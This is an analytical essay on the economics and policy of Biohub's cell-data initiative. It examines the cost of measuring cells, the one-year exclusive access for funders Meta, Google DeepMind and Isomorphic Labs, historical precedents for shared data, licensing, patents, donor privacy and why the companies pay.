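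The Reuters story that KSL carried doesn't explain why Rives thinks a model will need "billions and eventually trillions" of cells, but the number of possible experiments suggests a reason. Illumina plans to switch 20,000 genes on and off in 250 cell types, which makes 10 million combinations. At 400 cells per combination, that would take 4 billion cells. Many diseases involve several genes at once, and 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs. Testing every pair in all 250 cell types would take 20 trillion cells. Nobody would run all of those experiments, and a good model should be able to predict most of the results from a sample, but the sample size needed is unknown.

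### What $300 million could buy

At one cent per cell, $300 million would buy data on 30 billion cells, and a trillion cells would cost $10 billion. Some kits do cost about one cent per cell, but they cover only part of the work, which is preparing cells for sequencing. 10x Genomics' *Chromium Single Cell* advertised one such kit at less than a cent per cell in 2024. *Sequencing Costs*, an online price comparison, lists Scale Bio's largest kit at $28,000 for two million cells, or 1.4 cents each, and a smaller Illumina kit at about 3 cents per cell.

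Sequencing can cost more than the kit. Dartmouth's *Single Cell Genomics*, a university laboratory's price list, recommends 20,000 reads (short stretches of sequence) per cell for one common method. Novogene's *Advance Your Single-Cell Research!* (2026) prices extra sequencing at $2.40 per "M", which presumably means a million reads. At that price, 20,000 reads cost 4.8 cents, and adding the 1.4-cent kit brings the total to 6.2 cents per cell. If researchers also discard a third of the cells, as Marson's team did, each usable cell costs about 9.4 cents.

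| What the price covers | Cost per cell | Cells for $300 million | Cost of a trillion cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kit only, at about the lowest advertised price | 1 cent | 30 billion | $10 billion |
| Kit and sequencing | 6.2 cents | 4.8 billion | $62 billion |
| Kit and sequencing, per usable cell | 9.4 cents | 3.2 billion | $94 billion |

Biohub would probably pay less than these retail prices for sequencing, because it buys in bulk and works directly with equipment makers. But the table leaves out donors, cell culture, guides, drugs, staff, machines, storage and failed experiments. It is also based on spending all $300 million on single-cell RNA data, although some of the money may pay for imaging and new instruments. A few billion cells is a reasonable estimate of what the $300 million could buy at today's prices. To buy a trillion usable cells, Biohub would need the cost to fall to 0.03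 cents per cell, about 1/300 of the highest figure in the table.

Laboratory capacity is also a limit. Illumina's *Perturb sequencing 5M cells in 5 days* (2026) reports that Broad Clinical Labs profiled five million cells in five days. At a million cells a day, one laboratory would need more than eight years to measure 3 billion cells, so two could do it within the initiative's five years. Measuring a trillion cells in five years would take about 550 laboratories working at that rate every day.

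## One year of exclusive access for the companies, then public release

Most scientists will have to wait for the data the companies pay for. Rives told Reuters that commercial funders get "embargo periods" in which they can work on the data before it becomes public, as KSL reported. The wait will be one year, according to Axios' interview with Rives, which Constantin and China's *Science and Technology Daily* cite.

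In genomics, an "embargo" often restricts only when other scientists can publish on the data. ENCODE, a US-funded project to catalogue the working parts of the human genome, at one stage put its data online immediately and asked other scientists to wait nine months before publishing on it. This protected the credit of the scientists who had done the experiments. Biohub's embargo keeps outsiders from using the data at all, so it also gives the companies a commercial lead.

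### Which data the rule covers

Press reports differ on how much data the companies will have to themselves. Constantin wrote that they get a year of exclusive access to "the data", which could mean everything the initiative produces. *Science and Technology Daily* reported that the exclusive year covers only data the companies helped to develop.

The narrower rule is more likely. Reuters also linked the head start to companies that fund a dataset, and Rives said government-funded work will carry no such restriction. Biohub would also have little reason to withhold results from an experiment it funded alone.

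Even the narrower rule could cover much of the new data, because several funders may pay for the same experiment. Biohub, the companies and the Department of Energy plan to spend about $1.3 billion in total. If Biohub spends the companies' $300 million on separate experiments, the rule applies to about 23% of the total. If it pools the $300 million with its own $500 million, and any company money triggers the exclusive year, the rule applies to about 62%. These percentages are only a rough guide to the share of the data covered, because some of the money will go to instruments.

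Joint work with government laboratories could complicate the companies' exclusive access. The Department of Energy's facilities are usually free for scientists who publish their results, but they normally charge the full cost to users who want to keep their results private. If one of the department's microscopes imaged a company-funded sample for free, Biohub would have to decide whether the companies could still have the data a year before the public.

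It is also unclear who gets early access. Rives spoke of "the groups" working on the data, which suggests that the funders share it, but Meta may not see data that Isomorphic Labs paid for. Biohub's own AI researchers will probably have early access too, since Biohub is preparing the data for training. A university laboratory that runs a company-funded experiment will have the results but may have to wait a year to publish them, which would be a problem for a doctoral student who needs a paper to graduate.

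### When the data become public

Rives expects the first dataset around October 2027. If company money helps pay for it, it should become public around October 2028. The initiative's five years end in April 2031, so company-funded data from its last year would become public between then and April 2032. Somebody will have to keep the servers running and release that data after the programme ends.

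These dates are based on the year starting when the companies receive the data, but Biohub has not said when it starts. For example, a laboratory might measure cells from April to October 2027 and then send the files to the companies. Biohub might then need until April 2028 to check the data and convert it to a common format.

| The year starts when | The data become public | Companies' lead after receiving the files |
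|---|---|---|
| The laboratory measures each batch | April to October 2028, batch by batch | 6 to 12 months |
| The companies receive the files | October 2028 | 12 months |
| Biohub finishes its checks | April 2029 | 18 months |

The same one-year rule could therefore give the companies from six to 18 months of exclusive access. The middle row fits Rives's words best, because he described a period in which the funders "can work on the data". If Biohub waits for its checks to finish, slow checking would lengthen the companies' lead, and Biohub would have less reason to hurry.

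The wait also applies to each new dataset, so outsiders would stay a year behind for as long as the programme runs. If Biohub delivered one company-funded dataset each October from 2027 to 2030, the companies would have four at the end of 2030 and the public three. The public would have 75% of the data if all four were the same size, but only 47% if each were twice as large as the one before, which is plausible because measuring cells keeps getting cheaper.

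### Whether delayed data are open

Biohub promised open and freely available data in April but gave no release date, so a one-year delay does not strictly break the promise. Still, most readers would have expected release soon after the data were ready. Chan later described the initiative as "an open scientific foundation for all" in Biohub's *Protein Modeling, Cell Imaging and Patient-Powered Science*. In October, Biohub again called the result "an open resource for the research community", while Rives disclosed the year of exclusive access in interviews.

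Biohub had already agreed to a similar delay before it made the April promise. On 12 January 2026 it announced a joint project with Arc Institute and Tahoe Therapeutics, a company that builds AI models of cells. Tahoe will produce data on more than 120 million cells, covering 225,000 combinations of a drug and a patient's cells. All three organisations are funding the project. Arc Institute says they will share the data among themselves first and "ultimately" make it public, but gives no date. Biohub seems to have considered data open as long as it is eventually released to the public.

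The company-funded data won't meet the definition of open data during the exclusive year, because most people won't be able to get them, but they may meet it afterwards. "Delayed open data" would be a more accurate name. Research funders have been moving away from such delays, at least for papers. Until July 2025 the NIH, now one of Biohub's partners, let journals keep papers from NIH-funded research behind a paywall for up to 12 months. It now requires free access as soon as a paper is published.

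*Science and Technology Daily* noted that release dates and terms may differ between datasets. A researcher who combines five of the initiative's datasets may therefore have to check five sets of conditions. A "single point of access" would be much more useful if it displayed the conditions for each dataset.

### The cost of a late start

The delay mainly hurts academics and smaller companies. A start-up that builds cell models would get the 2027 data only after Google DeepMind had been training on it for a year, and the start-up's investors would know that. An academic group might spend months on a finding that one of the companies had already made.

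Rives's answer, as Constantin quoted it, is that "we have to have some incentive for commercial players". If the companies would not have paid without a head start, outsiders are better off waiting a year, because otherwise they would get no company-funded data at all. If the companies would have paid anyway, outsiders are waiting a year unnecessarily.

The one-year delay is worthwhile for outsiders if the companies were likely enough to refuse to pay without it. As a rough calculation, suppose the data stay useful for ten years and are equally valuable in each. Outsiders then lose about a tenth of the benefit by waiting a year, so they still gain overall if the chance of a refusal was more than one in ten. If better experiments make the data obsolete after three years, that chance has to be more than one in three. The first year is probably worth the most to a start-up competing with Google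 DeepMind, which raises the required chance for that company.

### The company consortia at UK Biobank

UK Biobank, a British health study with half a million volunteers, has made several similar deals with drug companies. It holds the volunteers' blood samples and health records, and the companies pay for expensive measurements on the samples in return for a period of exclusive use of the results.

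| Project | Who paid | Exclusive period | Who can use the data afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50,000 exomes | Regeneron and GSK | "Brief" | Approved researchers |
| Remaining exomes | Regeneron and seven other companies | "Limited" | Approved researchers |
| Proteins in the first 300,000 samples | 14 companies | Nine months | Approved researchers |
| Biohub's company-funded data | Meta, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs | One year, as reported | The public; licence not announced |

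An exome is the roughly 2% of a person's genome that codes for proteins. The drug company Regeneron sequenced the exomes in its own centre. It started in 2017 with GSK, and the two companies had a "brief exclusive research period" with the first 50,000 exomes, according to Cambridge Network. In January 2018 five more companies joined Regeneron to pay for the rest, and two others followed. Each of these seven gave $10 million, according to Pfizer, which was one of them.

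UK Biobank announced in 2018 that, with the companies' money, the data would be available by 2019 instead of 2022, although Regeneron (2018) gave 2020 as its target for sequencing all 500,000 people. UK Biobank declared the project complete in July 2022, with exomes from more than 470,000 participants. Researchers did get large parts of the data earlier, and without the companies the whole project might have finished well after 2022. But anyone planning work around Biohub's date of October 2027 should allow for a delay in the experiments as well as the exclusive year.

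In the exome project, AbbVie, Biogen and Pfizer used their exclusive period to analyse the first 300,000 exomes. On 8 July 2021, they opened a free website that links rare genetic variants to diseases (Science|Business, *Pfizer, Biogen, Abbvie launch genetic database based on exome sequencing data*, 2021). Other researchers could look up the results there about two months before they could get the underlying data. The companies also posted a manuscript but temporarily withdrew it at UK Biobank's request, according to UK Biobank's *Availability of exome sequence data*. UK Biobank stressed that the results were still valid. It probably objected because outside scientists could not yet check the paper against the data.

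This episode supports both sides. The companies did get the first findings before everyone else, which is what critics of exclusivity object to, but they also made many of those findings public before they had to release any data. Westfair Online reported that the consortium's members had committed in advance to making all significant findings public.

The protein project is the closest match to Biohub's arrangement. In a pilot, 13 companies paid to measure nearly 3,000 proteins in the blood of 54,000 volunteers, and UK Biobank released the data to approved researchers in October 2023. The main paper reported more than 14,000 links between genetic variants and protein levels, most of them previously unknown. By January 2025 other papers had cited it more than 400 times, and scientists had used the data to study breast cancer, heart disease and Parkinson's disease. Company funding did not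 stop outsiders from making good use of the data, but the citations don't measure how much more they would have found with an earlier start.

In January 2025, UK Biobank announced a much larger study, of up to 5,400 proteins per sample. Fourteen companies, including Isomorphic Labs and its fellow Alphabet company Calico, are paying for the first 300,000 samples and get nine months of exclusive access. At least one of Biohub's three funders has therefore paid for shared data with a shorter exclusive period than Biohub's, although it shared the cost with 13 other companies and may have paid much less.

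Some companies have funded open data without getting a head start. In 1999 ten drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, set up the SNP Consortium to map common differences in human DNA, and they released the map to everyone at the same time. The consortium cost about $45 million, far less than the $300 million Biohub has raised from three companies. Rives is probably right that companies need some incentive to give that much, but it's less clear that they needed a full year of exclusive access.

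Biohub could also have agreed to more restrictive terms. In August 2025, Tahoe planned to produce data on a billion cells and share it with a single partner, according to UCSF's *Tahoe Therapeutics Raises $30M to Build World's Largest Dataset*. The companies could have made a similar deal or built private datasets, and other scientists might never have seen the results.

### The 24-hour rule of the Human Genome Project

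Biohub compares its initiative to the Human Genome Project, which released its data much faster. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, the project's leaders agreed that laboratories should post online each assembled stretch of DNA sequence longer than about 1,000 letters, preferably within 24 hours. They wanted to prevent laboratories from duplicating each other's work and to keep the human genome in the public domain. Biohub is now working with two of the project's main funders, the Department of Energy and the NIH, and with one of its largest laboratories, the Sanger Institute.

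Governments and charities paid for the public project, so no company needed persuading, and the Bermuda rule therefore does not refute Rives. The equivalent part of Biohub's effort, the government-funded work, also has no exclusive period. A 24-hour deadline would suit cell experiments badly because, although a stretch of DNA sequence is useful by itself, a day's output from a perturbation experiment may lack the unperturbed cells needed for comparison.

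The genome project had a commercial rival, Celera, whose history provides some of the best evidence on how temporary restrictions affect later research. Celera sequenced the genome at the same time and charged for access to its data. Its restrictions on any gene lasted two years at most, because they ended when the public project sequenced the same gene. In a 2013 paper, *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that had been restricted with genes that had always been public. She estimated that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development on its genes by 20% to 30%, and the gap persisted after the restrictions had ended.

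If delay works the same way for cell data, the calculation above understates the loss, because outsiders would lose more than the year itself. Scientists may build their tools and careers around whatever data are available first and never switch. The two cases differ, though. Celera's data covered particular genes, so researchers could work on other genes instead. Biohub's exclusive year also has a fixed end, so people can plan for it. The loss from Biohub's delay may well be smaller than 20%, but it is unlikely to be zero.

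### Licences, patents and trained models

After the year ends, the licence will determine who can use the data and for what. If it only requires users to credit the source, a small drug company could train a commercial model on the data. Biohub's existing single-cell collection, CELLxGENE, has this kind of licence, so Biohub may choose it again. A non-commercial licence would suit most academics but would shut out the small company permanently rather than for a year, while the companies funding the work could keep their own rights under their contracts.

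A company can also use its head start to file patents. For example, it could learn from the data that blocking a certain gene calms inflamed immune cells, then design and patent a molecule that blocks it. In the United States, it could not patent the cell measurements themselves, which are not inventions, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that nobody can patent a natural gene merely by isolating it. Public release can prevent later patents on whatever the data make obvious, but it doesn't affect applications already filed.

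Outsiders may not know about such an application at first, because patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after the first filing. Suppose Isomorphic Labs receives a dataset in October 2027 and files in September 2028. The data become public the next month, and a university group starts work on the same gene. The group could work for 17 months, until March 2030, before the application is published. It would still have made scientific progress, but it might be unable to sell a similar drug.

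UK Biobank reduces this problem by requiring the companies in its protein project to return their results, which other approved researchers can then use. This gives outsiders more than the raw measurements, though it doesn't forbid patents. Biohub has not announced a similar requirement for Meta, Google DeepMind or Isomorphic Labs.

Biohub also has not said who will own models trained during the exclusive year. A company would normally keep the models it trains, and they could stay private even after the data became public. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 largely on the Protein Data Bank, which anyone can download, but released the trained model in November 2024 only for non-commercial academic use.

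### Donors' consent and privacy

Privacy could limit access for much longer than a year. Cells from human donors carry the donors' DNA, and RNA sequencing picks up some of the same genetic differences. Biohub's 2025 plan included cells from 10,000 people, chosen because their genes differ. Removing names does not fully protect donors. A team led by Gamze Gürsoy at Columbia University showed in 2024 that a table of gene counts can be enough to link a donor to a genetic record held elsewhere.

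The usual solution is to publish the gene counts and keep the raw sequences in a controlled archive, where researchers must apply for access and explain what they want to do. If Biohub does this, many users will hardly be affected, because they need only the counts. A group studying how inherited differences change a drug's effect will need the raw data and will have to apply. Some of the NIH's human datasets already work this way, so even without an exclusive period, not all government-funded data is freely downloadable.

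Controlled data can still be very useful. All of UK Biobank's exome and protein data are controlled, and approved researchers analyse them on a restricted cloud platform. More than 19,000 researchers were using UK Biobank's data in early 2025. But applying for access takes time and usually requires an institution's backing, so it is harder for a small company or a scientist in a poor country.

Consent is a separate problem from privacy. New donors can sign a form that mentions AI training, commercial use and the exclusive year. People who gave samples years ago may have agreed only to academic research, or to research on one disease. Biohub would then need to ask them for new consent or leave their cells out.

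Cell lines can raise the same problem, even after decades in laboratories. In March 2013 researchers at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory published the genome of HeLa cells, which descend from the tumour of Henrietta Lacks, an American woman who died in 1951. Doctors had taken the cells without her consent. The researchers took the genome offline after her family objected, and that August the NIH agreed to require applications for access to HeLa genome data, with members of the Lacks family helping to review them.

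## Why competitors pay for data that others will use

Companies that help pay for Biohub's data can use it about a year before other companies get it for free. Each company should therefore prefer to let the others pay and use the data anyway, which economists call free riding. If every company did this, none would pay and all would have less data. Meta, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs still committed $300 million.

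### When paying is worthwhile

A contribution pays for extra data, which the company will use along with everyone else. It also gives the company a head start over rivals that don't pay, and keeps it from falling a year behind rivals that do. The company should pay if:

value of the extra data + value of its head start + harm it avoids > its contribution

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies are competing to build cell models and each is deciding whether to contribute $100 million. Each contribution buys data worth $45 million to each of the five, including those that pay nothing. Being a year ahead of one rival is worth $20 million, and being a year behind one costs $10 million.

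Without the head start Biohub offers, a company would spend $100 million to gain $45 million, so none would pay. All five would be worse off as a result, because if they all paid, each would get data worth $225 million for its $100 million.

| Rivals already paying | Extra data | Head start | Harm avoided | Total benefit | Worth $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $45 million | $80 million | $0 | $125 million | Yes |
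| 1 | $45 million | $60 million | $10 million | $115 million | Yes |
| 2 | $45 million | $40 million | $20 million | $105 million | Yes |
| 3 | $45 million | $20 million | $30 million | $95 million | No |
| 4 | $45 million | $0 | $40 million | $85 million | No |

The head start loses value as more companies join, because there are fewer rivals to be ahead of. The first company to pay leads four rivals, the third leads only two, and the fifth leads nobody. The harm of staying out also grows as companies join, but only half as fast as the head start loses value, so three companies pay and two don't.

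The two companies that stay out do better than the three that pay. Each outsider gets data worth $135 million and loses $30 million by being behind three rivals, so it gains $105 million without paying. Each payer gets the same data and a head start worth $40 million, but gains only $75 million after its contribution. It still has no reason to drop out, because it would then gain only $70 million. Free riding continues, but the head start makes it worthwhile for some companies to pay.

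The result depends heavily on how much the companies fear falling behind. If being a year behind a rival cost $20 million instead of $10 million, the total benefit would be $125 million in every row, and all five would pay. Companies racing to build the best AI models may well put the cost that high. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs have less to fear from each other because Alphabet controls both, but OpenAI, Anthropic and every large drug company are still outside the agreement.

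### Sharing a cost that is too large for one company

Jaderberg said in Biohub's October announcement that the work requires "scaling past the limits of what any single organization can produce today", which is a reason for a company to help fund shared data rather than build a private dataset.

The prices of cell measurements support him. At retail prices, the full $300 million would pay to measure only a few billion of the trillions of cells that Rives thinks a model will eventually need. If the three companies split the cost equally and share their early access, each can use three times as much data as it could have bought alone. Each also risks less money on a kind of model that nobody has yet shown to work.

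Time is also a constraint. Rives told Reuters that the work would normally take decades and that the partners want to finish it in five years, KSL reported. A company working alone would need to find donors, rare tissue and many laboratories with spare capacity. Biohub's partner institutes may already have these.

The ten drug companies in the SNP Consortium had a similar reason to share costs in 1999. A SNP (single nucleotide polymorphism) is a place where one letter of DNA differs between people, and researchers use maps of SNPs to find genes that affect disease. Russo wrote in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms* that the companies could contribute a few million dollars each or spend tens of millions working slowly alone. In a summary for the NIH, the SNP Consortium (1999) listed "cost & risk sharing" among its reasons. The consortium had also considered waiting for academics to make the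 map, or leaving the work to specialised firms and buying licences later.

Each company committed $3 million over two years and the Wellcome Trust $14 million, for a total of $44 million. At the launch in April, California Healthline's *HUMAN GENOME* reported $25 million from the companies and $20 million from the trust, but the consortium's own figures, from July, are probably more reliable. The project's goal was to identify 300,000 SNPs, and it found more than 1.5 million, according to Coghill.

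These companies paid without getting a head start. Each contributed $3 million, about 7% of the budget. If that paid for about 7% of the map, contributing was worthwhile for any company that valued the whole map at more than $44 million. That is plausible for a large drug company that would otherwise have spent tens of millions on its own map. By the same reasoning, a company would help fund Biohub's $800 million initiative without a head start only if it expected the data to be worth more than $800 million to itself alone.

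The SNP Consortium was also buying a better-defined product. Its laboratories had quarterly targets, and it could end the contracts of those that missed them. Nobody knows yet how many cells must be measured to build a good virtual cell, so Biohub's funders are taking a bigger risk with more money. That may be why they wanted something extra in return.

Cost is a weak explanation, mainly because any one of these companies could afford $300 million. Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion in November, and Meta and Alphabet are far richer. Cost would also explain only why the companies work together. It wouldn't explain why they let outsiders have the results, since they could have split the cost of a dataset and kept it private.

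The companies may have preferred a private dataset and accepted public release as a condition of working with Biohub. A charity has to serve the public, so it would struggle to justify keeping research secret permanently for three sponsors. Academic scientists also need to publish. On this view, the companies are buying a year's lead on data from laboratories that would not have worked for them in secret.

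### Competing on models and drugs instead of data

A company may not mind sharing data if it expects to win with a better model, more computing power or better drugs. Cheap data helps such a company the way cheap steel helps a carmaker, even though other carmakers can buy the same steel.

The Protein Data Bank is the best example. It opened in 1971 with seven protein structures, and scientists around the world added the rest, mostly with public money. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 on about 170,000 of these structures. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, point out that CASP, a competition between methods of predicting protein structures, showed how well AlphaFold2 worked. The other entrants could use the same public structures, so Google DeepMind's advantage came from its model, computing and people.

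The archive's American operators have estimated that determining a structure costs about $100,000 on average. At that rate, the 170,000 structures would have cost Google DeepMind about $17 billion to produce. It paid nothing for them. Google DeepMind therefore has good reason to want public data on cells, but the same history suggests that it should let someone else pay for it.

Most of the cell data don't exist yet. Governments and charities took almost fifty years to put enough data in the Protein Data Bank for AlphaFold2 to learn from. A company that expects to make money from an accurate cell model might rather pay now and have the data in 2028 than wait decades to get them for free. The legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg (2000) argued similarly in *Genomics in the public domain* that faster basic research could bring drug and seed companies new products and profits sooner, and that they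 might prefer academics to do that research with public funds.

Jin Xin, deputy head of a life sciences institute in Shenzhen, told *Science and Technology Daily* that as open data improve, companies may compete less on any single advantage in data or algorithms. He thinks they will compete more on their combined ability to produce good data, build general models, test predictions and turn them into treatments, so he still expects producing data to matter.

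The exclusive year suggests that these companies do compete on data. If early access gave them no advantage, Rives would not need to offer it as an incentive. A better explanation may be that new data are very valuable for the first year or two, while a company trains its models and looks for drug targets, and much less valuable once newer data arrive. A company could then want a temporary lead without caring much who uses the data later.

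### Making private data more useful

Drug companies rarely publish the results of their own experiments. A company might, for example, have tested 5,000 of its own molecules on liver cells. If its laboratory used a different waiting time and recorded doses differently from everyone else, a model can't easily learn from its results and Biohub's together. If the company and Biohub used the same standards and included the same reference tissue, the company could train a model on both sets of results. It would then have the same open data as its rivals, plus results for 5,000 molecules that nobody else has tested.

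Eisenberg described how this worked with genes. If a university published part of a gene's sequence and a company had secretly sequenced another part, only the company could combine them. It might then patent the full gene, which it could not have done without the university's data.

Public standards can also help a company persuade regulators. The SNP Consortium's members hoped to sell drugs whose safety depended on a patient's genes, so doctors would need reliable genetic tests. The members expected approval to be easier if the tests used public markers that any scientist could check. A cell model trained partly on public data could have the same advantage if a drug company ever used its predictions in a regulatory application, although regulators would still want to see the experiments.

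The SNP Consortium said it wanted its map to become an international industry standard. Biohub also promises common standards, but they are probably a minor reason for the $300 million. Anyone can use a public standard without paying, and Biohub had started work on its standards at least a year before the companies contributed. A funder might pay to influence a standard, for example to avoid converting its old files, but that should cost far less than $300 million.

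This explanation would also predict funding from the large drug companies, which have the most private experiments to combine with Biohub's data. None of them has joined so far, and two of the three funders are mainly AI companies.

### Stopping a rival from owning the data

A company may also pay for public data because it fears that a rival will otherwise own something it needs. This was a serious worry in the early 1990s, when Human Genome Sciences was building a private database of human gene sequences. It gave the drug company SmithKline Beecham favoured access in a deal worth $125 million, BioWorld reported. Its competitor Incyte sold subscriptions to six drugmakers for a total of $100 million, about $17 million each. Companies were also applying for patents on short fragments of active genes, so a drug company might have needed licences from many owners to study one disease.

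The drug company Merck was several years behind SmithKline Beecham when it announced in September 1994 that it would pay Washington University in St. Louis to sequence gene fragments and publish them. The first data came out in February 1995. Nobody, including Merck, got the sequences early or could delay or restrict them, according to Human Genome News' *Collaborations Multiply Research, Commercial Benefits* (1996). In the months after the first release, use of the public database that held the sequences rose more than tenfold.

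By 1998 the project, known as the Merck Gene Index, had published over 800,000 sequences. *A New Dynamism in the Public Domain* (Merges, 2004) cites an estimate that the project cost Merck several million dollars. Merck probably spent less to make these sequences public than an Incyte customer typically paid for a subscription.

Merck's stated reason was that it competed on drugs. Jeff Sturchio, its director of science and technology policy, told BioWorld that gene sequencing was "only the beginning of a whole line of inquiry" and that the sequences were a basic research tool. Merges instead emphasises that a company can protect itself from other people's patents by publishing first, because nobody can patent a sequence as a new discovery once it is public. He calls this a "property-preempting investment". He also quotes the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who argued that Merck knew others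 would free ride and paid anyway, because the harm from being blocked was much greater than the value of having the sequences to itself.

It's less clear how well this worked. BioCentury's *Merck's move met with disdain* (1994) reported that genomics companies dismissed the project as too little and too late. In 2000, Eisenberg thought it probably would not prevent patents on full genes. In 2004, Merges concluded that it had helped reduce the threat from patents on gene fragments.

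Within about a week of Merck's announcement, Human Genome Sciences and its partners said they would soon open their own database to non-commercial scientists. They had been working on this for three months, but a Human Genome Sciences executive told BioWorld that the stir over Merck had partly prompted them to announce it. In return for access to the full database, the companies kept an option to license any patentable discovery a scientist made with it. Merck's sequences had no such condition, so they were more useful to anyone who wanted to start a company.

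The SNP Consortium was more open about wanting to prevent patents. Drug companies were nervous about the French company Genset, which planned to finish a private map of 60,000 SNPs by the end of 1999, according to BioWorld. The consortium filed patent applications to prove when it had found each SNP, and planned to give up the patent rights when it published. It also held back each SNP until it had mapped the SNP's position in the genome, so that rivals could not use a half-finished result to get a patent. A comment in The Independent called the consortium "a nice piece of anti-competitive work" aimed at smaller sequencing companies. Eisenberg noted that the companies that praised public data were often behind in a sequencing race.

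Patents are a weaker reason to fund cell data in 2026, because US patents can't cover the measurements themselves. A rival's private dataset also doesn't stop anyone else from measuring the same cells. Ownership could still be a problem if the data cost so much that only one company could afford them. Merges gives the example of IBM, which spent heavily on Linux, a free operating system, and weakened the control that Windows gave Microsoft over the market. Meta and Alphabet might similarly each prefer a public dataset to one the other owns.

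The companies didn't need to pay to get a public alternative to data owned by a rival, because Biohub had already promised $500 million for open research before any of them joined. Their money could only make that alternative larger or faster. None of them has said that it wants to stop a rival from owning cell data, although a company would be unlikely to announce that motive. Fear of a rival's head start is a more believable reason to pay, because only the companies that pay can avoid being a year behind.

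### What other AI companies chose in 2026

On 15 September 2026, three weeks before the Biohub agreement, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that governs OpenAI, announced more than $125 million in grants for public health data. Mahajan and Trefethen, who announced the programme, argued that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to pay for them. They see this free-riding problem as a good reason for a foundation to fund them.

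The largest grant with a published amount is $40 million to the University of North Carolina (UNC) for data on personalised cancer vaccines, according to ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research to improve* (2026). These vaccines train the immune system to recognise markers on a patient's tumour. Doctors now predict the markers from the tumour's DNA, but UNC will measure them directly in hundreds of tumours.

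Another grant will help OpenADMET measure how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules, and run open competitions in predicting it. A similar combination of public data and contests led to AlphaFold2. A third grant will go to CTD Commons, which will try to obtain and publish the regulatory files of failed drugs. Those data already exist, but the companies that own them have had little reason to share them.

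The foundation has not announced a head start for OpenAI or anyone else. So donors can fund public data for AI on this scale without exclusive use, and Biohub might have raised some of its $300 million from philanthropists on better terms for outsiders. The comparison is imperfect because a foundation doesn't have to justify its grants as good business, while managers at Meta or Alphabet may have to show shareholders what their company gets for its money. A year's lead is easier to justify to shareholders than a general benefit to science. OpenAI can also train its models on the new data, so the foundation's grants may help the company even without a head start.

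Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, confirmed to Reuters that the company has set up its own biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area (*Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program*, Ya Libnan, 2026). He said that Anthropic, like most biotech companies, does some experiments itself and some with outside partners. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery, but did not say what it was for.

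Kauderer-Abrams described laboratory work as the final test in biology, which suggests that Anthropic uses its laboratory at least partly to check its models' predictions. A company needs the results of such checks quickly and may want to keep them secret, but the checks don't require billions of cells. Anthropic could therefore run private tests and still train on Biohub's data when they become public. Its laboratory is only weak evidence that companies are unwilling to share basic data.

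Anthropic also bought a biotech AI start-up for $400 million in stock, according to The News International's *Anthropic sets up biology lab to expand AI drug research* (2026). That is more than the $300 million that Meta, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs are together paying Biohub. Anthropic was buying drug-development tools, not a dataset, but the purchase shows that a single AI company can spend this much on biology. The companies paying Biohub could presumably have done the same.

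Other companies keep their cell data private or sell access to it. The investor Luca Giani told Davis (2026), in *Big Tech's AI ambitions could be a boon for biotech startups*, that large AI companies' demand for proprietary biological data could give biotech companies new revenue. Giani's firm, Alumni Ventures, backs start-ups, so he has a reason to be optimistic about this market. Tahoe Therapeutics gave away a dataset of 100 million cells in 2025, before it planned its billion-cell dataset for a single partner. The free dataset may have worked partly as an advertisement for the private one.

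Companies probably compete on some kinds of data and share others, which would explain why they buy exclusive data while Alphabet and Meta also fund a dataset that everyone will eventually have. A broad survey of how ordinary cells respond to well-known drugs is expensive and useful to everyone, so it makes sense to split the cost. Data on a company's own experimental molecules are cheaper and reveal what the company is working on, so it has good reason to keep them private.

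The exclusive year also makes more sense on this view. A large shared cost and competition in other areas can explain why the companies accept public release. But they could have used the public data without paying, so the year's head start is the best available explanation for why they paid.

Biohub's plan to recruit drug companies should help show what funders are paying for. Each new funder with early access reduces the current funders' lead, so if many drug companies join anyway, they probably care more about getting the data made than about being ahead. Biohub could then offer later funders a shorter exclusive period. If each drug company instead demands a dataset that even the other funders can't see for a year, it is probably paying mostly for the lead.

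## What each company gains

A year of exclusive access to Biohub's cell data is worth most to a company that can turn the data into something it sells. Isomorphic Labs comes closest because it designs drugs. Google DeepMind builds the kind of models the data are meant to train, but it often lets other scientists use them. Meta's reasons are the hardest to explain, since it sells no drugs and closed its protein research team in 2023. It is also paying a charity that its chief executive co-founded.

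Isomorphic has explained publicly why it joined. Google DeepMind and Meta don't seem to have published their own explanations, so their reasons mostly have to be inferred from their research, their products and what their leaders have said about biology.

### Isomorphic Labs

Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, said in Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) that the initiative would "push the industry closer to the next significant breakthrough for biology", which almost any drug company could say. Isomorphic's funding announcement six weeks later doesn't mention Biohub, but it explains more about why the company would want cell data. Isomorphic plans to "expand deeper into new biology" and build a network of partners to study how diseases work. Hassabis said the $5 billion in funding would help the company build "foundational biology models" and deepen its understanding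 of disease.

Isomorphic's drug design engine, IsoDDE, works mainly at the scale of molecules. For example, the psoriasis drug deucravacitinib blocks a protein called TYK2. A chemist who wants a better drug needs a molecule that binds tightly to TYK2 but not to its three close relatives in the JAK family. IsoDDE can predict how a candidate molecule fits into each protein and how tightly it binds. In February 2026, Isomorphic reported that IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of how drug-like molecules fit into proteins.

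But the chemist first has to know that blocking TYK2 is a good idea, and a binding prediction doesn't show that. Gene-edit experiments can help, because they show what happens in an immune cell when TYK2 stops working. A molecule might also bind TYK2 perfectly and still harm liver cells because it binds something else that nobody thought to check. Drug experiments that measure thousands of genes in those cells could reveal the problem before anyone takes the drug.

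These questions matter a lot commercially. Duxin Sun and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about 90% of drugs that enter clinical trials fail. They attributed 40% to 50% of the failures to drugs not working well enough, about 30% to toxicity, and only 10% to 15% to poor drug-like properties, such as low absorption. A more precise molecule helps with absorption and with toxicity caused by hitting the wrong protein, but it doesn't help if the company chose the wrong target.

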